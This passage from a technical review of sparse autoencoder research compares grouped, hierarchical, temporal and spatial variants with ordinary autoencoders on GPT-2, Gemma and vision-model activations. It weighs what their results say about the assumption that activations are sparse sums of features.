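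The table compares SASA with ordinary autoencoders at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For the ordinary autoencoders, it gives the best score among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka on each measure. Lower is better on the two absorption measures, which count cases where a specific latent has taken over from a general one.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
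| Absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and countries | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA loses 1.3 percent of the model's prediction performance on this scale, about four times as much as BatchTopK, which loses 0.3 percent. Two of SASA's gains depend partly on how the tests are scored. The family absorption test counts a whole group as one unit but scores ordinary latents individually. The member test allows one group or up to six latents, so an autoencoder with a separate latent for each month can use only half of them. The reduction in first-letter absorption is better evidence because that test scores single coordinates for every model.

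A fixed group size is also an assumption. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, almost as high as for the best ordinary autoencoder. On synthetic data, groups matched to one-dimensional features spread over about four dimensions despite the penalty. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons in separate regions of its subspace. This could be a single feature for calendar terms or four features that share a group.

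Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested a similar design from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which applies it to vision models, on data with known features. Each block is a set of perpendicular directions, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and only the k blocks with the longest codes stay active. The artificial activations had 128 dimensions, and each was the sum of four features out of 128, half of them straight and half curved. The model had 256 blocks of three directions and k = 4, so its assumptions fitted the data almost perfectly.

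For each feature, the researchers took the block or latent whose activity best tracked it and measured how much of the feature's contribution it recovered. The average R² was 0.77 for blocks and 0.36 for latents of an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Part of that gap comes from comparing whole blocks with single latents, since a single latent cannot reproduce a curved feature. When the researchers grouped the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training by their activation patterns, it reached 0.65. On data whose features tended to occur together, the best such grouping fell to 0.59 while the blocks stayed at 0.77, so grouping during training does have an advantage.

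Even so, the blocks often split one feature between them, usually into two nearly perpendicular halves. Using exactly as many blocks as features didn't prevent this, and with k = 8 every feature was split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent. They failed to train a model that mixed blocks of one, two and three directions. Large blocks were selected most of the time, and correcting for size shifted the selections to small ones. They calculated that an ideal assignment of features to mixed blocks would have a lower loss than equal blocks, but training did not reach it. A poor fit from a grouped model may therefore be due to its training and not the activations.

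### Hierarchies

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another, so some designs build that relation in. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) orders the latents and requires the first m₁ of them to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents.

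A small case shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a general feature is active on 25 percent of tokens, and on a fifth of those a specific feature is active too. The two are at right angles with strength 1, and each active latent costs λ. A dictionary with absorption turns the general latent off whenever the specific feature is present and uses one latent for their sum. It reconstructs everything and saves 0.05λ per token on average. Now add the requirement that the general latent reconstruct the activation alone. On the 5 percent of tokens with both features, the correct dictionary misses only the specific feature, a squared error of 1, while the absorbing dictionary misses both, a squared error of 2. Absorption now costs an extra 0.05 per token, which exceeds its saving whenever λ is below 1. (If λ were above 1, activating a latent of strength 1 would not be worth its cost in the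 first place.)

In a toy model with parent and child features, Matryoshka training recovered the true directions, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed them. On Gemma 2 2B, according to the summary in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it substantially reduced absorption with competitive reconstruction. Matryoshka training takes more computation because it reconstructs each activation several times, and it does not guarantee that separate runs learn the same general latents. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments, Matryoshka had the least family absorption of the three ordinary designs, but BatchTopK had the least first-letter absorption.

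*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the autoencoder's one-step encoder with matching pursuit, which selects the latent with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. In the worked example with five directions, latents 3 and 4 generated the activation (1.3, 1.6, 0.9), but the one-step encoder chose latents 4 and 5. Matching pursuit also picks latent 4 first, at strength 2.06. Subtracting it leaves (0.064, −0.048, 0.9), whose dot product is 0.9 with latent 3 and 0.69 with latent 5, so matching pursuit picks latent 3 next. Its FVU is about 0.001, compared with 0.26 for the one-step encoder.

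*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that after each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just chosen, and the error keeps falling as the encoder adds latents. This procedure suits a hierarchy in which a general direction comes first and more specific ones refine it. However, the encoder has to run its steps in sequence. Jerpelea and Ananthram add that greedy subtraction encourages a new form of composite latent. A latent along the sum of two common features is often chosen first, even when the two separate latents would describe the activation more faithfully.

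*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines hierarchy with groups. A small ordinary autoencoder detects general concepts. Each of its latents has its own low-dimensional autoencoder, which represents the concept's possible values and runs only when that latent is active.

### Tokens as independent draws

All the designs so far encode each token separately. Lubana and colleagues explain what this assumes by treating training as Bayesian inference, in which the sparsity penalty R acts as a prior on the codes. Since the total penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior for a whole text is a product:

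p(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · exp(−λR(z₂)) · …

Under this prior, the code at one token is independent of the code at the next, and the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position.

Activations in text do not behave this way. Lubana and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in two language models. It rose steadily through the text but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. The 500 preceding activations together explained up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one. Part of that is expected, because 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 22 percent if activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, and more if they varied in fewer.

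An autoencoder can produce correct codes even when its prior doesn't match the data. For example, if every activation in a French text contains the same direction for French, an ordinary autoencoder can activate the same latent on every token. The prior matters when two codes fit an activation almost equally well. Information from neighbouring tokens could then help determine which code is correct, but the training objective doesn't use it.

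Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative from Lubana and colleagues, splits the activation at token t into two parts that share a dictionary D:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

The predictable code pₜ comes from an attention layer that combines the codes of earlier tokens. The new code nₜ comes from an ordinary sparse encoder applied to the remainder, and the sparsity penalty applies only to nₜ. The method is therefore a version of the sparse-plus-dense model in which the dense part comes from the context. The table gives the share of variance explained on Gemma 2 2B. The last two columns split the temporal model into its parts.

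| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal model | Predictable part alone | New part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The temporal model can use earlier tokens and any number of active units in its predictable part, yet it reconstructs no better than BatchTopK on web text and code. The predictable part makes up 74 to 80 percent of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11 to 17 percent of the variance. Much of what the context predicts is therefore probably close to constant, which an ordinary autoencoder can capture with its learned offset.

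The temporal model's advantage is in what its codes represent. Lubana and colleagues split activations into slow and fast changes over a text, then compared the similarity structure of the codes with that of each part, on a scale where 1 means identical. The temporal model's predictable codes scored 0.75 against the slow changes, while ordinary autoencoders' codes scored 0.35 to 0.37. In stories, the predictable codes were similar within an event and changed at its boundaries. They also linked the right words in misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat".

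This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a code built by averaging over earlier tokens changes slowly by design. A running average of an ordinary autoencoder's codes would be a useful control. An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers gave Gemma random walks on a graph of words, so it had to learn the graph from the text. They then replaced the final token's representation with that of another word. This changed the predictions as the graph implied for four of the nine words when they used the predictable code, and for none with any other code.

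Training on Llama models also often failed, with the new part taking over and leaving the predictable part useless, until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. The predictable part dominated the code in middle layers but not at a layer about 80 percent of the way through Llama. The researchers suggest that at this depth the model discards context it no longer needs. If so, the ordinary autoencoder's assumption might suit late layers.

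*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the dependence in the loss instead. It divides the latents into high-level and low-level ones and adds a term that rewards high-level codes for being similar on adjacent tokens and different across texts. The term does not apply to the low-level latents.

### Neighbouring patches in images

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption more thoroughly, but only on images. Vision transformers divide an image into small patches, each with its own activation. The paper points out that shuffling these activations leaves an ordinary autoencoder's loss unchanged, so a latent that covers a whole lawn has no advantage over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

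Their Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part s and a local part r, both sparse. It adds the penalty

(μ/2) · sum over neighbouring patches i and j of ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

and a matching term that discourages the local part from varying smoothly. Take a single row of patches in which a latent is active at strength 1 on four of them. The ordinary penalty is the same wherever the four are. The added term costs μ if they are adjacent, because there are two boundaries, and 4μ if they are isolated.

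On synthetic images with known concepts, the spatial version recovered the concepts better in 96 percent of comparisons. The data were smooth by design, though they were not generated from the exact prior that the method assumes. The spatial version always explained less variance than the ordinary autoencoder with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, and always explained more with JumpReLU. On DINOv2 activations from labelled photographs, it raised the F1 of the best TopK detector for each class from 57.5 to 65.4 percent of a supervised probe's F1. R² fell by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for fine detail.

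Mencattini and colleagues consider that loss of detail acceptable, because better reconstruction can come from latents that mix concepts. The lost detail matters more to the question of how activations are structured, since the vision model may use it. The results also may not apply to text, because adjacent patches often show the same object, while adjacent tokens are usually different words with different grammatical roles.

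### Does any of this reject sparsity?

Most of the alternatives change some other part of the assumption, and two of them drop the dictionary of features. The table shows which parts each one keeps.

| Model | Few active units | Contributions of features add | One direction per unit | Encodes each token or patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaDE | Yes | No | No, a landmark point | Yes |
| Groups or blocks | Yes, counted in groups | Yes | No | Yes |
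| Matryoshka and matching pursuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Only in the new part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spatial-SAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixture of local regions | One region, dense inside it | No | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model | No | No | No | Yes |

These results mostly refine the sparsity assumption. Grouped models are the clearest case, because they keep the sparse sum but let a single term have more than one direction. Their gains on GPT-2 count against the claim that every feature has a single direction, but not against the claim that few features are active at once. Matryoshka training and matching pursuit keep both claims and change how the dictionary or the code is found, so their gains are evidence that ordinary autoencoders learn the sparse structure badly.

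The temporal model comes closest to challenging the sparsity assumption, because the part it predicts from earlier tokens is dense. If activations contained a large dense component that ordinary latents miss, adding this part should have lowered the error noticeably, but it barely did. The model would miss a dense component unrelated to earlier tokens, so the result only limits how large a dense component predictable from context could be.

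On the language models tested, none of these alternatives clearly beat a strong sparse autoencoder at reconstruction for an equal budget. This is weak support for plain sparsity, because grouped models can't do better on that comparison and most of the others are also sparse. A stronger challenge has to come from a model that doesn't represent activations as sparse sums. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activation space as a collection of regions, each with a centre μₖ and a few local directions of variation Wₖ. An activation in region k is roughly μₖ plus a dense combination of the columns of Wₖ. One can count this model's active units and compare it with an autoencoder at the same number of bits.

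*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) drops both sparsity and linearity. It trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into realistic activations. During training, the model receives a mixture of an activation and noise, and predicts the difference between them. The model has no active units to count, so the equal-budget test does not apply. It could be compared with a sparse model by the probability each assigns to new activations, but the sparse model would first need a distribution over its codes, including which latents occur together, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't learn one.
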